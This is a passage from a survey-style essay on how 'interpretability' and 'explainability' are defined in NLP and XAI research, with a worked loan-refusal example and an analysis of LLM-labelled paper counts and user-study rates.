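Only the SHAP scores get the same label all three times. Authors don't always follow their own rules either. Ziems and colleagues assign "why" questions to explainability, yet they recommend interpretability for finding out what causes a chatbot to offer unprompted praise. Moshkovitz and colleagues' rule makes mechanistic interpretability a kind of explainability, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had also placed it within XAI in 2025, so the choice of "explainability" or "interpretability" in a paper's title is a poor guide to its contents.

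Much NLP research treats the two words as synonyms. Calderon and Reichart report this usage and give both words a single definition. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, acknowledge that others make finer distinctions but use the words interchangeably. Outside NLP, *Emergent, not Immanent*, the paper on XAI and Karen Barad's philosophy, also treats the terms as functionally equivalent. The more important disagreements are about what must be true before anyone can claim to have explained a model.

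### Definitions that describe the model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" has several meanings, and that papers routinely call models interpretable without specifying which they mean. Lipton traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what training optimises and what people want. One example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and fewer of them had died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive, and testing the model on past records would not have revealed the problem.

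Lipton separates post-hoc explanation from transparency, which comes in three forms:

- simulatability, where a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time;
- decomposability, where every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning;
- algorithmic transparency, where people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it always arrives at one solution.

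A model can be interpretable in one sense but not in another. Mathematicians understand well how a linear model learns, but nobody can work through one with thousands of inputs, and a small neural network might be easier to follow. Even a weight that is easy to read can mislead, since the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model's inputs also include age or immune status. Lipton therefore rejects the general claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, and asks researchers to specify a definition each time they call something interpretable.

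Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that no all-purpose definition is possible but draws a much stronger practical conclusion. An interpretable model, in Rudin's usage, is normally one whose form the designer has constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. A lender might require, for example, that the estimated risk never falls as debt rises. For records with meaningful columns, a common constraint is size. The designer then looks for the model $f$ that minimises

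$$\frac{1}{n}\,(\text{number of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f),$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and size might be the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place.

An algorithm called CORELS solved a problem of this kind for criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It returned three rules about age, sex and previous offences that predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use and that takes more than 130 factors. Having more factors to enter also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

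Rudin gives two main arguments against explaining a black box after the fact. The first is that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. The second is that two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. A model might predict arrests from age and criminal record without using race. Because both correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well by using race, and would then wrongly explain a prediction by the defendant's race. Rudin proposes calling such imitations summaries of predictions.

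The argument from imitation is the more convincing of the two. The claim that every explanation must be wrong assumes that an explanation stands in for the entire model. LIME's linear fit does this, but explanations in general do not. For example, the statement "The model never reads the applicant's name" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate, and calls DARPA's chart of that trade-off fictional because it isn't based on data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results led the team to correct errors in the data, which helped far more. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. However, this experience comes mostly from structured records,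 which have columns such as "age" or "debt" that text lacks. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but concede in their 2026 paper that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. The case for replacing black boxes is therefore much stronger for lenders than for chatbot developers.

Rudin suggested that the law might forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that organisations could then rarely, if ever, use black boxes for such decisions. It also says that most of applied Bayesian statistics could count as interpretable, which shows how broad the category becomes when each field sets its own constraints.

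Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it. They cite attention weights, which NLP researchers had taken as a built-in account of which words a model relied on before later experiments cast doubt on this. The objection applies to the many neural networks whose designers call one component readable and leave the rest opaque, but not to three rules that a judge can read in full.

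### Definitions that start with people

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain a system to people or present it to them "in understandable terms". But "explain" and "understandable" are themselves hard to define, and they admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Their account of when people need explanations and how to test them is more useful.

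Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are needed when designers can't fully specify what they want. This differs from ordinary uncertainty. A lender can measure how uncertain a repayment forecast is, but can't list in advance every way in which the forecasts might discriminate. An explanation gives someone a chance to notice what the specification left out. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for one when mistakes have no serious consequences, as with software that sorts mail by postcode, or when users already trust a system after long use, as with systems that prevent aircraft collisions.

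They describe three levels of evaluation, in decreasing order of cost:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts the explanation into the real task, for instance with doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do better.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task. They might use the explanation to predict the model's output, or work out which change to the input would alter it.
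- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree.

The simpler levels of evaluation depend on the more demanding ones. A shallow decision tree is a reasonable proxy for interpretability only if research has already found that people can use such trees. Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers had mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it".

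*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which most XAI researchers had ignored in favour of their own intuitions. One finding is that people ask why something happened instead of an alternative they expected, which Miller calls the foil. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason for either.

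When people explain something, they also name only one or two of its possibly endless causes, chosen to suit what the listener already knows, which is why Miller calls explanation social. Suppose a program labels a picture as a spider. A complete account would cover its legs, its eyes and its lack of wings or a stinger, but someone who took it for a beetle needs to hear only that it has eight legs instead of six. Naming a cause also usually satisfies people more than quoting probabilities. Miller concludes that finding and displaying the causes of a model's output is causal attribution, and that explaining takes further work.

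Miller deliberately limits this account to everyday explanations of particular events, so it doesn't cover most NLP interpretability research, which looks for general facts about models. Some of the philosophers Miller cites also deny that every "why" question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber think that a person who is simply curious wants an unbroken causal story. A researcher tracing how a classifier handles negation wants something close to that.

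Researchers disagree more sharply about whether an explanation must be true. Miller treats accuracy about the model as one aim among several, and suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if its purpose is to win trust. Lipton considers this a danger, and points to universities where words like "leadership" and "originality" have disguised racial discrimination in admissions. Rudin holds that an account that misstates what the model does is not an explanation.

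In a widely cited 2020 survey, Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an AI system as explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy for that audience to understand. They include the audience because the same details can help an engineer and mean nothing to a patient. Sokol and Flach similarly define explainability as a process in which people come to understand a system by reasoning about transparent information in light of what they already know. A decision tree with thousands of branches is transparent, since anyone can inspect it, but it isn't explainable in this sense if nobody can understand it. Using clarity as the criterion has a weakness, because a false account can also be very clear.

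*Emergent, not Immanent* goes furthest in this direction. It argues that explanations arise from the interaction between model, tool, person and setting, and rejects the assumption that they exist inside the model for a neutral tool to extract. The film review example gives some support to a weaker version of this view, because the score for "good" changed sign when the analyst deleted words instead of masking them. But the classifier's output for a particular text is the same no matter who runs it, so some claims about a model are right or wrong regardless of the audience.

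### A refused loan under three definitions

Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the bank lends at 0.70 or above. A typical applicant gets 0.75. One applicant gets 0.58, and the bank sends a letter with these SHAP scores, which treat a "hidden" factor as having its typical value. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing debt | −0.12 |
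| Late payments | −0.07 |
| Short time in current job | −0.04 |
| Income | +0.05 |
| Savings | +0.01 |

The list may well meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, since it uses terms that most people understand, but only a test with people could confirm this. Predicting the decision from the list is easy, because the scores take the estimate from 0.75 down to 0.58. Doshi-Velez and Kim's other task, finding a change that would reverse the decision, is harder. Most readers would probably say that the applicant should reduce the debt to a typical level, which appears to add 0.12 and bring the estimate to exactly 0.70.

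That answer could easily be wrong. High debt and late payments are both signs of financial trouble, so their effects may overlap. Say that debt alone would lower the estimate by 0.16 and late payments alone by 0.11, but the two together lower it by only 0.19. The Shapley formula gives debt the average of its effect when it comes first and when it comes second,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(0.16 + (0.19 - 0.11)\bigr) = 0.12,$$

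which is the figure in the letter. With late payments still on the record, though, a typical level of debt would raise the estimate by just 0.08, to 0.66, and the bank would refuse again. The list passes one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests and fails the other.

Miller would call the list an attribution. It compares the applicant with a typical one, but the applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, or perhaps why a colleague on the same salary got a loan, or why the bank said yes last year. Each of these foils needs a different answer. To explain why it refused instead of approving, the bank could write that the applicant's debt and late payments together made the difference, since typical values for both would have given 0.77.

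A sentence like that is a counterfactual explanation. In the usual formulation, one searches for the altered application $z$ that is closest to the real one, $x$, and that the model $f$ would approve:

$$\min_{z}\; d(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) \geq 0.70.$$

*Semantics and explanation* (2020) finds that this fits Miller's account well because it is contrastive. The paper also describes a weakness of the method: in deep neural networks, the same search produces adversarial examples. These are alterations, often too slight for a person to notice, that flip the output for no meaningful reason. The bank would also have to choose the distance $d$, and so decide how many dollars of debt equal one late payment.

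Rudin would accept neither the list nor the sentence. The list summarises what the model predicts without showing how, and the sentence gives the smallest change that would secure a loan, which differs from one applicant to another. Neither helps a loan officer judge how much to adjust the estimate for something missing from the database, such as a job offer. Rudin would have the bank use a scoring rule short enough to publish. If the bank's model only added up five published numbers, the same kind of list would satisfy Rudin because it would be the model. Miller would still want someone to pick out the part that answers the applicant's question.

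Publishing the rule can let people game it, as Lipton noticed in real credit scoring. The American company FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a simple linear model. Borrowers can raise their scores by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before, which leaves them no better able to repay. Rudin generally blames such gaming on badly designed scores, since improving one's score ought to require becoming more creditworthy. This is a fair requirement, but meeting it takes more than making the score interpretable.

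### Faithfulness and communication in NLP

Miller's and Arrieta's definitions leave open whether an explanation matches the model, and NLP researchers have contributed most on this question. Jacovi and Goldberg found no formal definition of faithfulness in the NLP literature, only a variety of tests. They identified three assumptions behind these tests, which they describe but do not defend.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A researcher who relies on it will call a method unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions, or if its explanation can be used to make predictions and these differ from the model's. The assumption is false in general. Rudin's imitation that uses race is a counterexample, and a method might be correct to explain it differently from the original model.

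Under the *prediction assumption*, a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should then stay nearly the same when the input and output hardly change. One bad case therefore counts against an explanation method, though no practical number of good cases can establish it. The assumption is also hard to apply to language, where the smallest possible change is a whole word or character, and a change as small as adding "not" can greatly alter a sentence's meaning.

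The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that they contribute independently. Heatmaps depend on it, and so do erasure tests, which remove the highest-scoring words and check whether the output changes. In the film review, masking "not" changes the probability by 0.8, which suggests that it matters a great deal. Masking only "good" changes the probability from 0.1 to only 0.3. The heatmap does rather well on both tests, although the largest effect here was an interaction, which the assumption rules out.

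Jacovi and Goldberg also insist that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also rule out using people's task performance as a test. A system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though every heatmap was unfaithful. This system would succeed in Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding evaluation, in which real experts perform the real task. That evaluation measures usefulness, so finding out how the model reached its answer requires a different test.

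Like Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg think that an explanation of a complex model always loses information, but they do not conclude that people should stop producing such explanations. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of it. Researchers could then say that a method is faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable for one region of inputs but not another. Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal measure for others to develop. Their proposal suits language models better than Rudin's does, because language models have no readable substitute. In a criminal court, however, "faithful enough" would be hard to defend when three readable rules predict as well as the complex model.

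Calderon and Reichart define an interpretability method as any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of an NLP system, where the mechanism can be the whole system or a single component. An explanation also communicates those insights to stakeholders in understandable terms. With SHAP, for example, computing the values is extraction, while choosing which values to show, drawing the chart and telling the reader how to interpret it are communication. Calderon and Reichart note that most NLP research concerns extraction. Under their distinction, a probing study can be good interpretability research even if it explains nothing to anyone outside the laboratory.

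The definition is very broad, however. They justify it with the example of a regulator who only needs to know that a model performs about equally well for two groups of people. Comparing the model's error rates for the two groups would then count as interpretability.

### Whether the concept is needed

The philosopher Maya Krishnan used a similar example in 2019 to argue the opposite. Krishnan holds that "interpretability" and related terms are unclear, and that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, which they can often achieve more directly. A regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination can compare how the model treats equally creditworthy people from different groups without looking inside it. Calderon and Reichart would call this audit interpretability, but Krishnan considers it a reason to do without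 interpretability.

The argument works well for goals that someone can state in advance, but less well for the incomplete goals that Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind, because an audit finds only the disparities that the auditor thought to measure. LIME, for example, exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on e-mail headers when nobody was looking for it. Krishnan's argument also has little bearing on research whose goal is to understand the model, as in most studies of what language models learn about grammar.

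### Definitions before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that explanations are worth having, but complain that researchers invent methods first and ask later, if at all, what the methods should achieve. Few recent papers at the main machine-learning conferences define their goals formally. The word "explanation" is vague, and so are particular types of explanation, such as those that describe a model in terms of "concepts" without specifying what a concept is. The same vagueness affects individual settings, such as LIME's weighting of altered texts. In the film review, changing this weighting moved the score for "good" from zero to +0.1, and no definition settles which score is right.

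They ask researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom, and to make claims that an experiment could refute. Their model case is the counterfactual explanation, which has a precise objective. They acknowledge that a precise objective doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, since the smallest change that would get an applicant a loan might be to the applicant's age. The distance $d$ is also a free setting of the kind they criticise in LIME.

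The paper exempts research on a model's internals whose main purpose is scientific understanding, and criticises methods that promise to be useful to stakeholders. The exemption is reasonable, since a study of how a network represents plural nouns doesn't need to help loan applicants. But whether a paper qualifies depends on the purpose its authors claim for it. Elhage and colleagues studied tiny transformers partly in the hope of catching dangerous behaviour in large ones, so their work also promises to be useful to developers. Exempt research still needs to define its terms, because a scientific claim that a network contains a "concept" also needs a testable meaning.

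One of the three objections that Moshkovitz and colleagues consider is that the field is too immature for foundations, because many current methods are broken and researchers would do better to discard them and explore. They answer that foundations can be goals and tests for methods that nobody has invented yet, not only theorems about existing ones.

Critics might also say that quick, unrigorous methods help practitioners now, while foundational work takes years. The paper's reply is that sound principles will eventually bring larger, more lasting gains and save researchers from dead ends. This forecast may be true, but the paper offers little evidence for it.

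The most serious objection comes from the history of deep learning, where methods worked long before any theory explained why. Moshkovitz and colleagues' best reply is that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since predictions measurably improved, and that explainability has nothing comparable. For example, when two attribution methods disagree about a loan decision, there is no known correct answer to check them against.

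The history of probing gives the critics more support. Researchers built probes before they had a clear idea of what a successful probe would prove. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity only after probes had succeeded on untrained networks too, so the better definition came from a method's failure. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow for this order, since they describe definitions as logically prior but let researchers start anywhere, including with an application. They therefore require only that researchers have a definition and a test by the time they publish a claim, which is hard to object to.

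None of this requires a single definition of explanation or interpretability. Rudin thinks one is impossible, and Moshkovitz and colleagues want definitions that fit the purpose of each explanation. Calderon and Reichart's definition is broad enough to cover both the invented bank letter and a study of induction heads, which makes it useful for a survey, but it can't be used to judge the quality of either. Miller's narrower definition would exclude most of what NLP researchers do. It would be more useful for each paper to specify the behaviour it explains, the people it is for and the result that would prove it wrong. An example of such a claim is "This list shows applicants which single change would get them the loan", which is false of the bank letter.

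The case for a common meaning is stronger for "faithful", because people who rely on an explanation usually assume that it is true of the model. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge reads an explanation of a defendant's predicted risk and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. But Moshkovitz and colleagues note that existing tests of faithfulness measure different things, and a method can pass some and fail others. Until that changes, a researcher who calls an explanation faithful should name the test it passed.

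## Classifying the papers: what each field explains, and for whom

Definitions show how authors would like to divide the subject, but not which methods they work on or who those methods are for. Finding that out requires classifying thousands of papers, more than a few people can read. In two recent studies, researchers therefore used a language model to label the papers and checked a sample of the labels by hand. Calderon and Reichart compared NLP with other disciplines, and Moshkovitz and colleagues compared machine-learning conferences with ACL.

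### How a language model sorted the papers

Calderon and Reichart searched Semantic Scholar with a long list of phrases such as "LLM explainability" and "black-box NLP". They kept papers whose title or abstract contained both a language-technology term and an interpretability term, which left 14,676. The interpretability terms included "understanding", so many papers on how well language models understand text must have got through. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to screen each title and abstract, which removed 86% of the papers. The remaining 2,009, published between 2015 and 2024, used, proposed or discussed an interpretability method for text.

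Gemini also labelled each paper's research field, its type of method, the part of the system it explained, and whether the explanation was local or global. It labelled each paper three times, and the majority label was used. One of the two researchers then labelled 100 random papers by hand. Gemini's labels matched the researcher's for the type of method on 92% of these papers and for the part of the system on 93%, and 96% of the papers Gemini had accepted were relevant. Calderon and Reichart summarise this as agreement of over 90%, but agreement on local versus global was 81%, and it exceeds 90% only if cases with an "unknown" label are excluded. They don't report how many relevant papers Gemini rejected.

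Calderon and Reichart merged computer science with NLP, so an XAI specialist who applies SHAP to text counts as an NLP researcher in their study. The 514 papers "outside NLP" come from medicine, psychology, neuroscience, the social sciences and other fields. The study therefore compares people who mostly build language technology with people who mostly use it, rather than NLP with XAI.

Gemini did not label the audience either. Calderon and Reichart inferred it from the field, reasoning that most people with a use for NLP research are developers and most people in other fields are not. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) criticises their account of stakeholders for putting businesses and end users in one group, although the two can want different things from an explanation. With the refused loan, for example, the bank may want to satisfy a regulator while the applicant wants to know how to get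 the money. The paper also criticises the account for including a class called "society" that could cover everybody. These criticisms don't affect the counts, but they limit what the counts can show about who wants which explanation.

### Builders and users of language models

| Type of method | NLP and computer science (1,495 papers) | Other fields (514 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution other than LIME and SHAP | 32.8% | 39.0% |
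| Natural-language explanations | 14.8% | 15.0% |
| Probing | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| Adversarial attacks | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| LIME and SHAP | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Clustering | 2.3% | 9.7% |

(Clustering sorts texts into groups, often by their internal representations, and then describes each group. The table leaves out several other categories, including models that are readable by design.)

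Mechanistic interpretability differs most clearly between the two columns, with 167 papers in the first and nine in the second. Calderon and Reichart's separate label for what a paper explains gives a similar result. Research on internal components, such as neurons and attention heads, makes up about five times as large a share of papers in NLP as elsewhere. LIME and SHAP are more than twice as common outside NLP.

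Even in NLP, two-thirds of papers explain how the system as a whole gets from input to output, as LIME does, rather than studying its internal components. Feature attribution is the most common type of method in both columns, although its share within NLP fell from about 45% in 2017 to about 30% in 2024. Nearly all the work on internal components happens in NLP and computer science, but it makes up a minority of NLP's interpretability work.

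The labels also bear on the argument about the word "mechanistic", which Barez and colleagues reserve for work that tests a causal claim by intervention. Gemini marked 5.2% of the NLP papers, or roughly 78, as using a causal method. Even if all of those were mechanistic, more than half of the 167 mechanistic papers would lack the causal label. Some of them surely do intervene on the model, because Gemini labelled the papers from their abstracts alone, and an abstract can describe patching without calling it causal. Still, the abstracts often use the word "mechanistic" without mentioning a causal test.

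Calderon and Reichart offer two reasons why other fields differ from NLP. People who don't develop models care less about model internals, and LIME and SHAP come with well-documented software that anyone who knows some Python can run. Calderon and Reichart consider the second a bad reason to choose a method, and urge NLP researchers to write code that is easier to use. Paper counts can't separate these reasons from each other or from a third possibility, that a hospital or a sociologist using a commercial chatbot usually has no access to its activations.

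### Local explanations for patients, global ones for brains

In healthcare (here, medicine and psychology), 66.5% of papers gave local explanations, while in neuroscience 75% gave global ones. Calderon and Reichart attribute this difference to what people in each field need, in line with their contrast between the physician and the scientist. In one study they cite, researchers used a model to learn about people. They interpreted its representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts.

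The explanation is plausible, but I wouldn't put much weight on the numbers behind it.

Local explanations make up 57.3% of the NLP papers too, so healthcare is only nine points ahead. The local-or-global label had the weakest agreement, and where Gemini's answer was "unknown", Calderon and Reichart assigned the label by type of method. They classed feature attributions and natural-language explanations as local, and probing and mechanistic interpretability as global. Since 64% of the neuroscience papers used probing, much of their preference for global explanations may simply reflect a preference for probing. The whole set contains only 32 probing papers from outside NLP, so there were also at most 50 neuroscience papers.

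"Probing" also has a special sense here, because the instructions to Gemini counted matching a model's activations to recordings of brain activity as probing. Neuroscientists who do this look inside language models as closely as any NLP researcher, but they do it to learn about the brain.

### Explanations that the model writes itself

The sharpest change in the data came with large language models. In the year to June 2022, no interpretability paper outside NLP used one, by Calderon and Reichart's count. Two years later, 50.7% did. Many of those papers relied on natural-language explanations, in which the model justifies its output in text. In 2023 and 2024, 48.7% of the papers outside NLP that used large language models used this method, compared with 6.2% of those that didn't. These percentages are consistent with 56 of 115 papers and 10 of 160. Within NLP the gap was smaller, at 30.8%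 compared with 10.9%.

Older methods were correspondingly rarer in the papers with large language models. Outside NLP, LIME and SHAP accounted for 17.5% of the papers without a large language model and 4.3% of those with one, while clustering accounted for 16.9% and 2.6%, respectively. Asking the model for an explanation is convenient. For example, a doctor who wants to know why a chatbot suggested a diagnosis can ask it in the next message, without installing any software.

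The answer may be fluent but have little to do with how the model reached the diagnosis. Unlike LIME, which has its faults but does test the model, a written justification involves no test. Calderon and Reichart call the rapid adoption of these explanations concerning because researchers still dispute whether the explanations are faithful. They ask NLP researchers to find out whether such explanations can replace better-studied methods.

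The 48.7% may overstate how many researchers wanted an explanation for somebody to read. Gemini was instructed to count chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, as a natural-language explanation. People often ask for this reasoning because it improves the answer, and a medical paper that did so for that reason could have received the same label.

### Machine-learning conferences and ACL

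Moshkovitz and colleagues examined a smaller group of papers with narrower questions. They searched the abstracts of papers from six NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR meetings between 2023 and 2025 for "explainable", "interpretable" and the two matching nouns, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining machine-learning models. They also used it to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. To check whether the results held elsewhere, they repeated the procedure for ACL 2025, which yielded 108 papers.

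The table gives the average of the six meetings, the most recent of them separately, and ACL. A paper can count in several rows.

| The paper claims to | Six machine-learning meetings, 2023–2025 | ICLR 2025 only | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% | 80% | 66% |
| be mainly about concept-based explanations | 31% | 34% | 25% |
| be mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 30% | 27% |
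| be mainly about feature attribution | 18% | 15% | 9% |
| define interpretability or explainability formally | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| test faithfulness | 56% | 61% | 55% |
| include a user study | 11% | 11% | 20% |

(Concept-based explanations describe a model in terms of ideas that people recognise, and include work on sparse autoencoders.)

Mechanistic interpretability, which looks inside models, had a larger share of the papers at ACL 2025 than at ICML 2023, mainly because the ICML papers are older. Its share grew from 8% at ICML 2023 to 30% at ICLR 2025, slightly more than at ACL that year. This fits the history of the mechanistic community, whose members long preferred general machine-learning conferences to NLP ones. ACL 2025 also had a smaller share of papers that score input words than ICML 2023, and this difference remains when ACL is compared with ICLR 2025.

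The ACL column also rests on very few papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues identified 108, but every ACL percentage in the table above matches a fraction of 56, which suggests that the model answered these questions for only about half of them. If so, 15 ACL papers were about mechanistic interpretability, 11 had user studies, five were about feature attribution and two contained a formal definition. With 11 papers out of 56, the true share of user studies could be anywhere from about 11% to 32% because of sampling error alone. ACL papers may well test explanations on people more often than machine-learning papers do, but one year's conference isn't enough to tell.

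If the difference is real, it contradicts the usual view that XAI focuses on users and NLP interpretability on models. A likely reason is that NLP researchers have always paid people to judge text, so asking them to judge explanations too takes little extra effort. Such judgements would tend to measure plausibility, and Gemini's question didn't distinguish a panel rating the wording of an explanation from a doctor using it to make a decision.

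Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the labels less thoroughly than Calderon and Reichart did. They answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with Gemini on 22 of them (88%). That is about one check for each of the 20 questions, far too few to show how well Gemini did on any particular one. This matters a great deal for rare features, because a model that gave the wrong answer 12% of the time would find user studies in 12% of papers even if none of them had one. Gemini probably did better than that on a question as concrete as whether a study involved real people. The share of papers it labeled as having user studies was also steady, between 9% and 11% at all six meetings, but a model that made the same mistake everywhere would also produce steady numbers.

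The low share of formal definitions matters to Moshkovitz and colleagues' argument that the field neglects its foundations. About a fifth of the machine-learning papers were mainly theoretical, but the theory usually dealt with side issues. Their criterion was rather strict, though, because they looked for a mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability itself. Hewitt and Liang's paper on probing defines selectivity precisely but defines neither of those words, so it might well have received a "no".

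Wording probably explains the largest disagreement between the two studies, which is over models meant to be interpretable by design. Calderon and Reichart put 6.6% of NLP papers in this category, while Moshkovitz and colleagues found 30% at ACL and 50% at the machine-learning meetings. Calderon and Reichart had Gemini choose one type of method from a list of twelve, so a paper about an interpretable model that used natural-language explanations could end up in either category. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked only whether a paper claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, a claim many authors readily make. By the paper's own standard, under which people must be able to follow the model's whole decision logic, the true share would surely be far lower. Jacovi and Goldberg would want someone to test such claims, which this kind of labeling only records.

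### How many papers test explanations on people?

Shares of 11% and 20% seem incompatible with the title of a short conference paper by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a professional librarian for three months on a search of Scopus, which found 18,254 XAI papers. A second search narrowed these to 253 whose title or abstract mentioned some kind of test or feedback involving people. Three people scored each of the 253. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation, and 128 had one. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

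Most of the gap comes from the second search, which required "human", "user" or "end-user" to come just before a word such as "evaluation", "test", "feedback" or "interview". It would find "user evaluation" but miss a paper that only used "user study", the most familiar name for such an experiment, or that only described the experiment in a sentence like "we showed the heatmaps to 40 radiologists". The 0.7% is a minimum because the other 18,001 papers were all counted as having no human evaluation, although nobody examined them.

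Other searches confirm that the figure is too low. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) searched only five years of nine conferences for terms related to user studies and found more than a hundred candidate papers.

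The studies also use different denominators. The 18,254 papers include any that mention XAI in the title or abstract, so presumably many of them run SHAP on a medical dataset and propose no new explanation to test. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted only papers mainly about explaining models, at conferences that reject most submissions. Few NLP interpretability papers would be in the Scopus set, since a phrase like "interpretability of language models" doesn't match the search.

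The best point of comparison is the hand-labelled count in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022). It covers 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences, including ACL, between 2014 and 2020.

| Study | Papers in the total | How it found tests on people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 2014–2020 | People read every paper | 22% |
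| Moshkovitz and colleagues, ACL | 108 identified, 2025 | A language model answered a question about each paper | 20% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, machine learning | 617 on explaining models, 2023–2025 | A language model answered a question about each paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mentioned XAI | A phrase search, then people read 253 papers | 0.7% |

At the leading conferences, probably between a tenth and a fifth of papers on explanation methods include a test with people. The share is likely to be lower in the XAI literature as a whole, but nobody has measured it properly. Suh and colleagues note that even if their search had missed nine out of ten papers with such a test, the share would reach only 7%. The figure in their title doesn't hold up, but these estimates still support their complaint that most claims of explainability go untested.

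Some of the papers without human tests had other evidence. Nauta and colleagues found that 58% of the papers they reviewed used a quantitative measure and that 33% offered only examples that looked convincing. The second group shrank over the years, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. NLP began from a similar position, as *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) reviewed 50 papers and found that 32 had no standard evaluation or only an informal one. Some papers may not need a user study. Suh and colleagues, like Moshkovitz and colleagues, exempt research that aims at scientific understanding, though they think such papers are a small minority of XAI.

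A user study can also be too weak to support the claim. Of the 128 papers that passed, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many used college students to judge explanations meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and some asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable. Eleven of the 253 papers cited an earlier article by Miller and two colleagues that called for this kind of testing, but five of those included none.

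Tests with the intended audience are rarer still. Of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found, 23% involved experts in the relevant field, which is about 16 of the 312 papers, or 5%.

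## Surveys and interviews: what researchers and practitioners want from explanations

Few papers test an explanation on its intended audience, so much of the evidence about what people want from explanations comes from asking them. Five studies published between 2019 and 2026 did this through surveys or interviews, mostly with people who build or study models rather than with loan applicants or patients.

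### Why people want explanations

Besides counting citations, Mosbach and colleagues ran a survey from March to June 2024. They advertised it through their own networks, on social media and on NLP mailing lists, and 138 people answered. Although 61% did not work on interpretability, 133 considered interpretability research important. From a list of possible reasons, 90% chose understanding what models can and can't do, 66% explaining models to users, 59% making models more trustworthy and 50% improving their capabilities.

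The 90% figure is less striking than it looks, because the survey form defined this research to include work on models' limitations and studies of training and bias. Someone could therefore call the research important without caring about probes or heatmaps. One respondent complained that the questions left out the alternatives, since useful research can still be a poor use of limited time and money.

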